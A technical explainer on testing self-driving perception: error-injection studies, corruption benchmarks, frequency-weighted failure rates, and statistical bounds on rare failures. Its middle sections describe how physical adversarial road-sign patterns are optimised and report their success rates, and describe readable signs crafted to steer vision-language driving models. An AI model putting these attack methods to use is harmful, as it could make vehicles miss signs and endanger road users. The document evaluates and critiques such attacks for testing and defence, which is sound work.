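Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street at a junction without signals, while five vehicles with right of way came from the left. They ran the simulation on an ordinary laptop, 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. They injected six kinds of error: missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind regions, delays, rotated positions and wrong distances. They used five levels of error probability.

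| Probability of an error | Accident odds compared with no injected errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.36–1.05 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.64–1.53 |
| 10% | 2.36 | 1.70–3.24 |
| 25% | 3.47 | 2.59–4.61 |
| 50% | 8.53 | 6.73–10.86 |

The odds are the probability of an accident divided by the probability of no accident. Judging from the published regression results, accidents happened in about 1.3% of the runs without injected errors. Odds 8.53 times as high correspond to an accident probability of about 10%.

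The first two rows do not show that a 5% error rate is harmless. In half of the injected runs, the software chose at random, once at the start, whether to inject an error, and any error lasted for the whole run. So at the 1% level, only about ten of nearly 1,000 runs contained an error. In the other half, the software chose again in every cycle of about 14.5 milliseconds, so most errors disappeared almost at once. Neither method reproduces errors of intermediate length, such as glare that hides a vehicle for two seconds.

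The baseline and injected runs must have differed in something besides the injected errors, perhaps the timing of the software. In the injected runs, the car came closer to other vehicles even at the 1% level, where the average minimum distance fell by 1.62 metres from the baseline's 8.62. For errors that lasted all run, the average fall across the five levels was 1.73 metres, but only about 18% of those runs contained an error. Even if the distance had dropped to zero in each run with an error, the average would have fallen by less than 1.6 metres. Comparisons among the injected runs are safer, and among them the odds at 50% are about 13 times the odds at 1%.

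The effect of an error depended heavily on the scene. Hiding the first crossing vehicle, or adding a phantom based on it, raised the accident odds to 6.09 times the baseline, while doing the same with the third vehicle lowered them to 0.24 times. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The study used only one junction, and these figures would probably change if the traffic came from the other side.

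### Corruption benchmarks

Most published figures on natural perturbations come from corruption benchmarks, which apply a fixed list of changes at fixed strengths. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C for image classifiers in 2019. Other researchers extended the idea to object detection, then to LiDAR, and more recently to planners and whole driving systems.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions to a forward-facing car camera. It applies 12 corruptions at five severity levels to ten clips, producing 600 corrupted clips and 76,800 corrupted frames. The original clips total about 43 seconds of driving, recorded on two days in Michigan. The clips keep their frames in order, so a tester can see whether misses occur in consecutive frames. However, they have no object boxes, so a tester has to label the objects before calculating a miss rate. The severity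 levels correspond to generator settings from 0.08 to 0.75, which do not measure how often a driver would meet such conditions.

Fu and colleagues tested end-to-end driving systems built on vision-language models, which learn from both images and text. The benchmark covers 12,146 scenes and scores each four-second plan from 0 to 100 based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Halving the brightness of clean images lowered AutoVLA's score from 89.48 to 80.41, but OneVL's only from 88.93 to 88.18. With snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of systems reversed their clean-image order.

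A system's score can drop only slightly under perturbation because the system makes little use of its camera. Fu and colleagues concluded this about one version of a system called NoRD after replacing its camera images with plain grey. That version lost only 0.30 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, but its clean score was just 76.57.

A test also overstates a system's robustness if the system was trained on the same corruptions. When the team trained a planner on blurred and darkened images, its loss under those two changes fell from 2.20 points to 0.38. Almost all the benefit on other corruptions came under motion blur, which closely resembles the blur used in training. Testers should therefore withhold some perturbations from the developers.

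In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a planned path led to a collision. They averaged the rate for each corruption over three severity levels. The last system in the table is their own and also uses LiDAR and radar.

| System | Uses a language model | Clean | Dark | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13% | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.69% | 1.18% |
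| VAD | No | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.89% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29% | 0.50% | 0.44% | 0.49% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58% | 0.55% | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM | Yes | 0.14% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.16% |

Estimating a failure rate requires absolute collision rates rather than the ratio of corrupted to clean rates. The ratio supports Liao and colleagues' conclusion that systems with a language model withstand sensor corruption better, since it reaches about nine for UniAD and stays near one for OpenEMMA. But OpenEMMA's ratio is low largely because OpenEMMA does badly on clean images. In the dark, UniAD still has fewer collisions than OpenEMMA, even though UniAD's ratio is 2.7 and OpenEMMA's is below one.

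### Why a benchmark average is not a failure rate

Benchmarks usually give every severity level the same weight. Suppose a detector fails at the following rates, and the car meets the five levels with the following frequencies:

| Severity | Failure rate | Share of encounters | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
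| 4 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.040% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.050% |

The plain average of the failure rates is 12.2%. Weighting each rate by how often its level occurs gives 0.113%, about a hundred times lower.

The plain average can rank detectors wrongly because the factor by which it overstates the failure rate differs between detectors. Suppose a second detector fails at rates of 0, 0.5, 2, 8 and 30%. Its plain average is 8.1%, which makes it look clearly better than the first, but its weighted rate is 0.132%, so it would fail more often on the road.

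The two most severe levels make up 0.5% of encounters but cause 80% of the failures. If level 5 occurred in 0.3% of encounters instead of 0.1%, the overall rate would rise from 0.113% to 0.213%. An error in the frequency of mild rain would matter much less. The tester should spend most of the effort on estimating how common the worst conditions are, which is difficult because they have the fewest records.

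### Where the frequencies can come from

Testers can use weather records to estimate how often fog, rain and snow occur. Many stations record visibility, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) converts it to fog density with α = 3/visibility. A tester can turn several years of hourly readings into a distribution of α and sample from it. The tester also needs to weight the hours by when the cars drive, since fog is often thickest around dawn and a taxi fleet may be busiest in the evening. An airport station may also miss fog in a nearby valley.

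This works for fog because α has a physical meaning. A tester given a severity of 0.35 on an arbitrary scale would first have to match it to something measurable, such as the loss of contrast in real images taken at a known visibility.

Fleet logs are better for dirt on lenses, wrong exposure, low sun and sensor faults, which weather stations don't record. But if the operator calls the cars in during heavy snow, the logs will contain very little of it. That is fine if the operating domain (the conditions in which the car may drive itself) excludes heavy snow, although the car may still meet the start of a storm before it can stop. A hundred thousand foggy frames in the logs may also come from only three foggy mornings, which are too few for a good estimate of how often fog occurs.

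Conditions also occur together. Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters and drops block part of the lens in 2%. Drops are on the lens mainly because it is raining, so both probably occur together in close to 2% of encounters, ten times the 0.2% that multiplying the two rates would give. Sampling whole moments from the records, with their actual combination of rain, light and dirt, is therefore safer than drawing each perturbation separately.

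Crash databases are useful for choosing which perturbations to test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used American and British databases, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of crashes. These databases can't be used to estimate how often such conditions occur, because they leave out the times drivers encountered them without crashing.

### When the frequencies are unknown

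If the tester can give only a range for how often a condition occurs, the simplest approach is to calculate the failure rate at both ends. In the example above, if level 5 occurs in 0.05% to 0.5% of encounters (with level 1 making up the difference), the failure rate lies between 0.088% and 0.313%. A cautious tester would report the upper figure and state the assumption behind it. The tester should also report the failure rate for each condition, so that anyone with better weather data can redo the calculation.

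Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, turn this idea into a general measure. Instead of fixing one perturbation distribution *Q*, the tester specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that could be true and takes the lowest probabilistic robustness within it:

$$NPPR(x) = \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \Pr_{\delta \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

The result can't be higher than the probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in the set 𝒬, or lower than the worst-case result. If 𝒬 has no restrictions beyond a maximum size of change, it includes distributions that always produce one failing perturbation, and the measure becomes identical to worst-case robustness. The result therefore depends largely on the choice of 𝒬.

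To estimate the minimum, the team trained a small neural network to shape a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions so that the classifier fails as often as possible. They then drew perturbations from the mixture and counted failures on test images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one classifier stayed correct under 97.2% of uniform random noise and 95.3% of Gaussian noise, with no pixel changing by more than 16/255. Under the learned distribution, it stayed correct 76.3% of the time. Under deliberate attacks, the figure was between 0 and about 3%. (All these figures leave out images that the classifier already got wrong.)

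The estimate is conservative compared with ordinary noise, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the search covers only mixtures of a certain form and may not find the worst of them. In theory, a distribution that can adapt to each image should do at least as much damage as one that cannot. In the reported results, however, the classifier was correct 84.2% of the time under the adaptive seven-component mixture and 73.3% under the non-adaptive one, so the adaptive search clearly did not find the worst mixture.

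The team tested only ordinary image classifiers, and a learned pattern of pixel changes may not resemble any real weather. For driving, it would make more sense to define 𝒬 physically, for example as every distribution in which visibility falls below 100 metres in at most 0.5% of encounters. The minimum would then describe a car that meets as much fog as is plausible given the records.

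## Putting altered road signs into the test

Fog and dirt vary by chance, so a tester can draw them at random from a perturbation distribution. A sticker designed to fool the car is a specific pattern that stays on the sign while the distance, angle and light change, so the tester fixes the pattern and draws the viewing conditions at random. The attack success rate is the share of draws in which the pattern has its intended effect.

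### How designers fit a pattern to many views

Researchers computed the first adversarial perturbations for single digital images, and many of these stopped working after a small change such as a different camera angle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts that some researchers concluded that attacks on physical objects were not a threat. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got around the problem by including the variation in the design. Their method, called expectation over transformations, searches for one pattern that fools the model on average over many random views:

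$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the surface of the original object, such as a clean sign, and *x*′ is an altered version. A view *t* turns the surface into the image a camera would record at some distance, angle and brightness, and *T* is the distribution of views. The first term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label. The function *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a visible change.

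Because the search maximises an average across views, the pattern can fail in some of them. A wider range of views also tends to require a larger change. Athalye and colleagues found that a smaller change is enough for a pattern to work under rotations of up to 30 degrees than under rotation, shifting and rescaling combined. This probably helps explain why people can easily see the alterations to the signs in most road experiments.

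### Measuring a fixed pattern

Once the pattern δ is fixed, the measurement is

$$ASR(\delta) = \Pr_{v \sim V}\big[f(v,\delta) \in F\big]$$

where *V* is the distribution of viewing conditions and *F* is the set of outcomes that count as a success for the attacker. This has the same form as the failure rate for natural perturbations, except that *Q* now puts all its probability on one pattern.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images and classified each one under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For 200 altered textures on simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of almost 22 percentage points, so some textures produced the attacker's label much less often than average.

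They also 3D-printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong object in 16%, and correctly in 2%. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The attack's success rate on the baseball is 59% if only "espresso" counts and 90% if any wrong label does. For a stop sign, a tester should usually count any wrong label, because a car that mistakes the sign for a yield sign may not stop.

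In the simulated tests, Athalye and colleagues drew the test views from the same distribution they had used to design the patterns. An attacker can only guess how cars will approach a sign, so a tester should base *V* on real approaches, even if the pattern was designed for different ones.

### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar objective to road signs. They added a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign and a penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce. They averaged over photographs of real signs as well as digital transformations, because simulated views can miss physical effects.

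The researchers attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves and knew completely. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, was 95.7% accurate.

The experiment had two stages. In the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign and approached at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a successful attack only if the classifier gave it the attacker's label and correctly labelled a clean sign in the matching view. This rule excludes errors that would have happened without the attack.

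| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Label the attacker wanted | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% of frames |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | – |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% of frames |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers resembling abstract art | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% of frames |

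The graffiti attack's 67% success rate depends heavily on the choice of positions. The attack succeeded in all seven positions at 15 feet or more, and all five of its failures were at 5 or 10 feet. Eight of the 15 positions were at those two distances, where a moving car spends very little time and usually can't stop before the line. Giving more weight to the farther positions would have raised the success rate well above 67%. But even the farthest position, 40 feet (about 12 metres), is closer than the 15 metres a car needs to brake hard from 30 mph, so the stationary test doesn't cover the distances that matter at that speed.

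The drive-by percentages are less precise than they look because the team describes only two consecutive recordings per test, and frames from the same approach to a sign are not independent.

The team also cropped every image by hand so that it showed little except the sign. When they repeated the abstract sticker test with partly random crops, LISA-CNN mislabeled the sign 90% of the time and gave the attacker's label 70% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the rates were 100% and 60%.

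### Whether detectors still saw the signs

A car has to find a sign in a full camera image before reading it. Jiajun Lu and colleagues raised this objection in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published images, and in the videos they detected them about as well as real ones.

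Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, attribute the difference in results to cropping by hand, which replaces the step in which a detector chooses its own boxes. The detector may place a box differently, rescale what is inside it, or use pixels from outside it, and any of these can disrupt an adversarial pattern. They argue that an attack that works only on a sign classifier poses no particular threat, because such a classifier has little use except as part of a detector.

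The objection was right about those signs, but nobody had designed them to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues then tried to design such signs by searching for patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 videos, and tested the patterns on other videos. The patterns worked well when the team inserted them digitally, but two of the three printed signs fooled the detector only occasionally. The third had a much more extreme pattern and worked better, although the team suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped.

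Eykholt's team replied with a short paper, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), and then a full study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. The stop sign can be detected in any of these 1,805 boxes, so the new objective lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them. The team's first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they also varied the sign's position and rotation at random during the design.

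They filmed from 30 feet until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign:

| | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

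The team designed the patterns with full knowledge of YOLO v2 and without using Faster R-CNN, so the last two columns measure how well the patterns carry over to a detector they were not designed to fool. Outdoors, they carry over rather poorly, and the real effect may be even weaker because Faster R-CNN reported a sign only if its score was at least 80%, while YOLO v2 needed only 10%. A sign with a score of 70% would therefore count as missed by Faster R-CNN but found by YOLO v2.

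These rates also include any frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) likewise divides fooled frames by all frames. The resulting error is probably small within 30 feet but larger in the stop-sign tests, which extend to 45 metres.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted expectation over transformations to Faster R-CNN, and its printed stop signs consistently fooled the detector. Whether a car then fails to stop depends on its tracker and braking distance. Results on production cars are mixed, partly because many commercial systems store signs they have already detected, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

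### Patches along the edge of a sign

Stickers over the word or number on a sign are easy to notice. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested patterns confined to a thin ring around the sign's edge that covered less than 10% of the image on average. They used four classifiers trained on Chinese traffic signs, with accuracies between 96.8% and 99.4%.

The physical test used altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both head-on and at 15 degrees to either side. The photographs were cropped before classification. All four classifiers classified the clean versions correctly under the same conditions, so errors on clean signs did not inflate the results.

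| Classifier | Role in the design | Photographs misread |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | The pattern targeted this classifier | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | Not used | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | Not used | 46.7% |
| MobileNet | Not used | 43.3% |

For GTSRB-CNN, the attack's success rate was similar at all three angles but fell as the distance increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that the small prints lost detail at longer range. Even when the attack failed, GTSRB-CNN's confidence in the correct label was on average about 0.34 below its maximum. A tester could use that drop to score near misses.

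The distances were short even after allowing for the size of the paper. If a printed sign filled the 21-centimetre width of an A4 sheet, it would look as large in a photograph taken from 1.5 metres as a 76-centimetre stop sign does from 5.4 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph can't stop in that distance. Since the success rate was already falling over this range, there is little reason to expect 78.3% at the distances where a car has to start braking.

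The team also selected which patterns to print, favouring those that transferred best between classifiers on screen. The percentages would therefore probably be lower for a random sample of the patterns the method produced.

### Signs that give instructions

Driving systems built on vision-language models can read text in a camera image, so an attacker might be able to influence them with an ordinary readable message, without altering an official sign.

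*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested altered signs on a driving model called DriveLM, two drone systems and a real robotic vehicle. The attacker cannot see the model's weights but can query it, and knows its task and standing instructions. The method searches over a sign's wording and appearance together, using several images of a scene so that the sign also works in images outside that set. The highest success rates were 81.8% on DriveLM and at least 87% on the robotic vehicle, so a typical sign might do worse.

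The outcome depended on the sign's colours as well as its wording. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed". When the team changed the sign's colours but kept the word, DriveLM decided to drive on. A tester who tried only one version of each message could easily miss the failure.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that turned right because of text in an advertisement. When told to drive forward, the same unprotected model ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign. These individual cases don't provide a failure rate, but they show why a test should count both obeying text that has no authority and disregarding a sign that does. If the test counted only the first kind of failure, a system could get a perfect score by ignoring all text.

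### Why an attack has no natural frequency

A tester can estimate how often dense fog occurs from weather records, and releasing a new detector doesn't make fog more frequent. An attacker, however, can study the new detector, choose the pattern that works best against it and put the altered sign where it will do the most damage. Testers therefore can't learn much about future altered signs from records of past ones, and when a developer fixes one weakness, the attacker may exploit another.

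*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* makes this point in terms of whether the attacker or the developer moves first. If the attacker uses a fixed method that doesn't depend on the developer's model, that method defines a distribution of altered signs. The developer can collect samples from it for training, and a tester can draw from it too. If the attacker designs the pattern after seeing the model, the tester has no fixed distribution to draw from.

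The order matters when judging a defence. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with stickers covering about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign. The team photographed the sign from four distances, between 0.76 and 4.58 metres, and ran four classifiers on each photograph. Without the defence, the classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and with it in 12 of 16. But the patterns targeted fixed models and not the defended networks, and the team leaves an attacker who adapts to the defence for future work. The remaining error rate of 4 in 16 thus applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or can't respond to it. (It also rests on only four photographs.)

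Such results warrant caution. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* cites later studies in which researchers found that a total of 18 published defences were less robust than their developers had reported. It also suggests checking that the measured failure rate does not fall as the attacker gains knowledge or freedom, because a stronger attacker can always do what a weaker one does. If the rate does fall, the search for strong patterns was probably inadequate.

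An attacker may not need a computed pattern. Covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides the sign from every detector. A tester should include these cases but count them as missing signs, because a better detector cannot help.

### Reporting a rate for a stated attacker

The tester can't estimate how often attacks will occur, so the result should be a failure rate conditional on a particular attacker. The report needs to state what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they may change, and how many patterns they may try. A result might read: "In daylight at 25 to 35 mph, an attacker makes the car miss a stop sign in half of encounters if they have the detector's weights, may cover 20% of that one sign, and may try 100 patterns."

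Each of these limits can change the rate considerably. In the 2018 detector experiments, the same kind of stickers hid the sign from the targeted detector in 63.5% of outdoor frames and from the other detector in 18.9%. Ji and colleagues found that a wider ring increased the success rate in digital tests but covered more of the sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) studies simple stickers placed in the same position on different road signs, so an attacker doesn't need to design a new pattern for each. Text attacks change none of the official sign's area, so their limit should describe what the attacker may place in view.

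The number of tries matters because the attacker will keep the best pattern. If each pattern has a probability *q* of working and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* patterns works is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 2% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one pattern works is 87%. The average success rate over all 100 patterns would be only about 2%, even though most attackers who tried them all would find one that works. Real patterns often share weaknesses, so the tries are not fully independent and the true chance would usually be lower. The attacker must also be able to tell which pattern works, for instance by querying the model or owning a similar car.

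If a tester tries 100 patterns in 20 trials each and picks the best one, its score will probably be partly due to luck. The tester should therefore measure that pattern again under newly drawn viewing conditions and report only the second result.

To see what the conditional rate would mean for a fleet, the tester can combine it with an assumed frequency:

$$p_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,p_{\text{natural}} + a\,p_{\text{attack}}$$

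Here *a* is the share of encounters that involve an altered sign, *p*<sub>attack</sub> is the failure rate in those encounters, and *p*<sub>natural</sub> is the rate in all the others. The tester can also use the equation to find how common altered signs would have to be to cause as many failures as everything else. If the natural failure rate is one in a million and half of encounters with an altered sign fail, that threshold is about two encounters in a million. Readers can then judge whether altered signs are that common, so the tester doesn't have to guess *a*.

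### One altered sign and many cars

Suppose one stop sign in a million is altered, cars pass all stop signs equally often, and perception fails in half of encounters with an altered sign. The average failure rate from attacks is then 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per stop-sign encounter, or one in two million.

If 100 cars running the same software pass the altered sign each day, about 50 will fail, all at the same junction. If it takes a week for someone to report and remove the sign, there will have been about 350 failures.

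Both calculations are correct, but the average doesn't show how unevenly the failures occur. Suppose a fleet has four million stop-sign encounters a week, which is roughly Waymo's weekly mileage combined with the earlier guess of one sign per mile. At 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter, it would average two failures a week. If its cars pass each sign 100 times a day, the fleet covers about 5,700 signs, and there is around a 0.6% chance that at least one is altered. So the fleet will most likely have no failures from altered signs, but if one of its signs is altered, it will have about 350 a week.

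Natural failures can also cluster at one place, for example where the low sun shines behind a sign every evening. But someone who alters a sign can choose the location. If they pick a junction that 1,000 of these cars pass each day, the expected number of failures rises to 500 a day. They could also pick a quieter junction where a car that runs the sign is more likely to hit someone. Treating the location as random therefore underestimates the risk.

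The number of failures also depends on how many cars share the weakness. Suppose the 100 cars are divided equally among four driving systems, and the pattern causes failures in 50% of encounters with the system it targets and 10% with each of the others. The expected total is 12.5 + 7.5 = 20 failures a day, compared with 50 if every car used the targeted system. Cars from different companies may still share a weakness if they use similar detectors or training data, so a tester should measure how often the pattern causes failures in systems it wasn't designed to target.

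The attack's success rate of one half does not show how failures are spread over the day. If success depends on small differences in each approach, failures will be scattered through the day. If the pattern works only in direct sunlight, nearly every car may fail on a sunny afternoon and none after dark. The daily total could be the same, but in the second case several cars in a row would run the sign, and an operator checking the junction at night would find nothing wrong. The tester should therefore report the success rate for each lighting condition, along with the expected number of failures per altered sign per day.

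## How many trials bound a rare failure rate

Once a tester has defined what counts as a failure and chosen the perturbation distribution, each trial is a random draw that either fails or passes. Most test campaigns on a reasonably good system produce very few failures or none. A campaign with no failures limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

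### When no trial fails

If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a test would finish with no failures less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.61.

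| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.00 million | 4.61 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30.0 million | 46.1 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million |

At ten seconds per simulation, three million trials take nearly a year on one machine or about eight hours on a thousand machines. Bounding the failure rate at 10⁻⁸ would take the thousand machines five weeks.

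The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular result. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock explain that once the test is over, the true rate either lies under the bound or doesn't. They add that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. A 50% confidence level requires only 0.69/*p* trials, less than a quarter of the number for 95%, so a bound is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

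Small tests rule out very little. Ten failure-free runs, as in the stop-sign simulations, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, thirty with up to 9.5%, and 2,000 with up to 0.15%. (With ten or thirty runs it's better to use the exact formula, since 3/*n* would give 30% and 10%.)

Even a very large test that finds no failures does not rule them out. For some properties, Webb and colleagues found no violations in ten billion random draws, although violations were known to exist. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate for those properties was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

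### When some trials fail

A test with failures still gives an upper bound. The tester finds the rate at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* trials would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The solution is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. With *k* = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For small *p*, the bound is about 4.74/*n* with one failure and 6.30/*n* with two.

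Statistical software usually returns a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% in each tail. For a test with no failures, the upper end of that interval is 3.69/*n*, which is a valid upper bound at 97.5% confidence rather than 95%.

The number of failures a test allows also affects how often a good system passes it. The last column of the table shows how low the true failure rate must be for the system to pass nine times in ten.

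| Failures allowed | 95% upper bound | Trials to show a rate below 10⁻⁶ | True rate needed to pass nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 3.00 million | 1 in 28 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 4.74 million | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 6.30 million | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10.5 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17.0 million | 1 in 2.4 million |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but a system that fails once in two million trials, half the allowed rate, would pass it only 22% of the time. A developer who expects the system to be only a few times better than the limit should plan a longer test that allows some failures. The developer has to choose the test before it starts, for reasons explained below under early stopping.

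### Bounding a rate and measuring it

Showing that a rate is below one in a million is much cheaper than finding out what the rate is. In *n* independent trials, the expected number of failures is *np*, and for small *p* its standard deviation is about √(*np*). Dividing one by the other gives the relative error of the estimated rate:

$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

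The precision therefore depends on how many failures the test produces. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/*p* trials. For *p* = 10⁻⁶, that is 100 million trials, about 33 times the three million failure-free trials needed for the bound. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) give the general formula in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, which is about 1/(*p*ε²) trials for a relative error of ε. Halving the error quadruples the number of trials. Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate that an error of 1% at the same failure rate would require ten billion simulations.

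This 10% is one standard error, so the estimate will be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To get within 10% of the true rate 95% of the time, the tester needs about 384 failures instead of 100.

When no trial fails, direct sampling gives an estimated failure rate of zero, but the true rate may still be above zero. Innes and Ramamoorthy list an estimate of 0.0 for their 10,000 crash-free runs. The corresponding upper bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is compatible with their final estimate but more than ten orders of magnitude above it.

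A bound is enough to decide whether a system meets a limit. A tester needs to measure the rate itself when it feeds into another calculation, such as a crash estimate, or when the tester wants to know whether a new version is better. Detecting that one version fails half as often as another takes about 47/*p* independent trials of each, where *p* is the higher rate. This allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number to about 16/*p* if the new version fails only where the old one also failed.

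### A million runs from a thousand scenes

All these formulas assume independent trials, and perturbation tests usually break that assumption. If a test applies 1,000 random perturbations to each of 1,000 recorded scenes and finds no failures, 3/*n* gives a bound of three in a million only by treating all million trials as independent.

That bound is correct for the average failure rate over those 1,000 scenes, but it doesn't extend to the roads the scenes came from. If the detector does poorly on signs in front of red brick and none of the 1,000 scenes includes such a sign, more perturbations of the same scenes will never reveal the problem.

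Statisticians handle this with a correlation. Let *q*ₛ be the failure rate under random perturbation of scene *s*, and let *p* be its average over all scenes. The within-scene correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_s)}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation ρ is zero if every scene has the same failure rate and one if each scene either always fails or never does. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that another random perturbation of a scene will cause a failure, given that one already has. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore not especially high, even for a system that fails once in a million trials overall.

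With *S* scenes and *m* perturbations of each, the estimated failure rate has the same variance as one from a smaller number of independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 scenes, 1,000 perturbations per scene and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 100.9, so the million runs give about as much information as 9,900 independent ones. Increasing *m* hardly helps, because *n*<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed *S*/ρ, which is 10,000 here.

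| Within-scene correlation | Equivalent independent trials | 95% bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 6 in a million |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 33 in a million |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 300 in a million |
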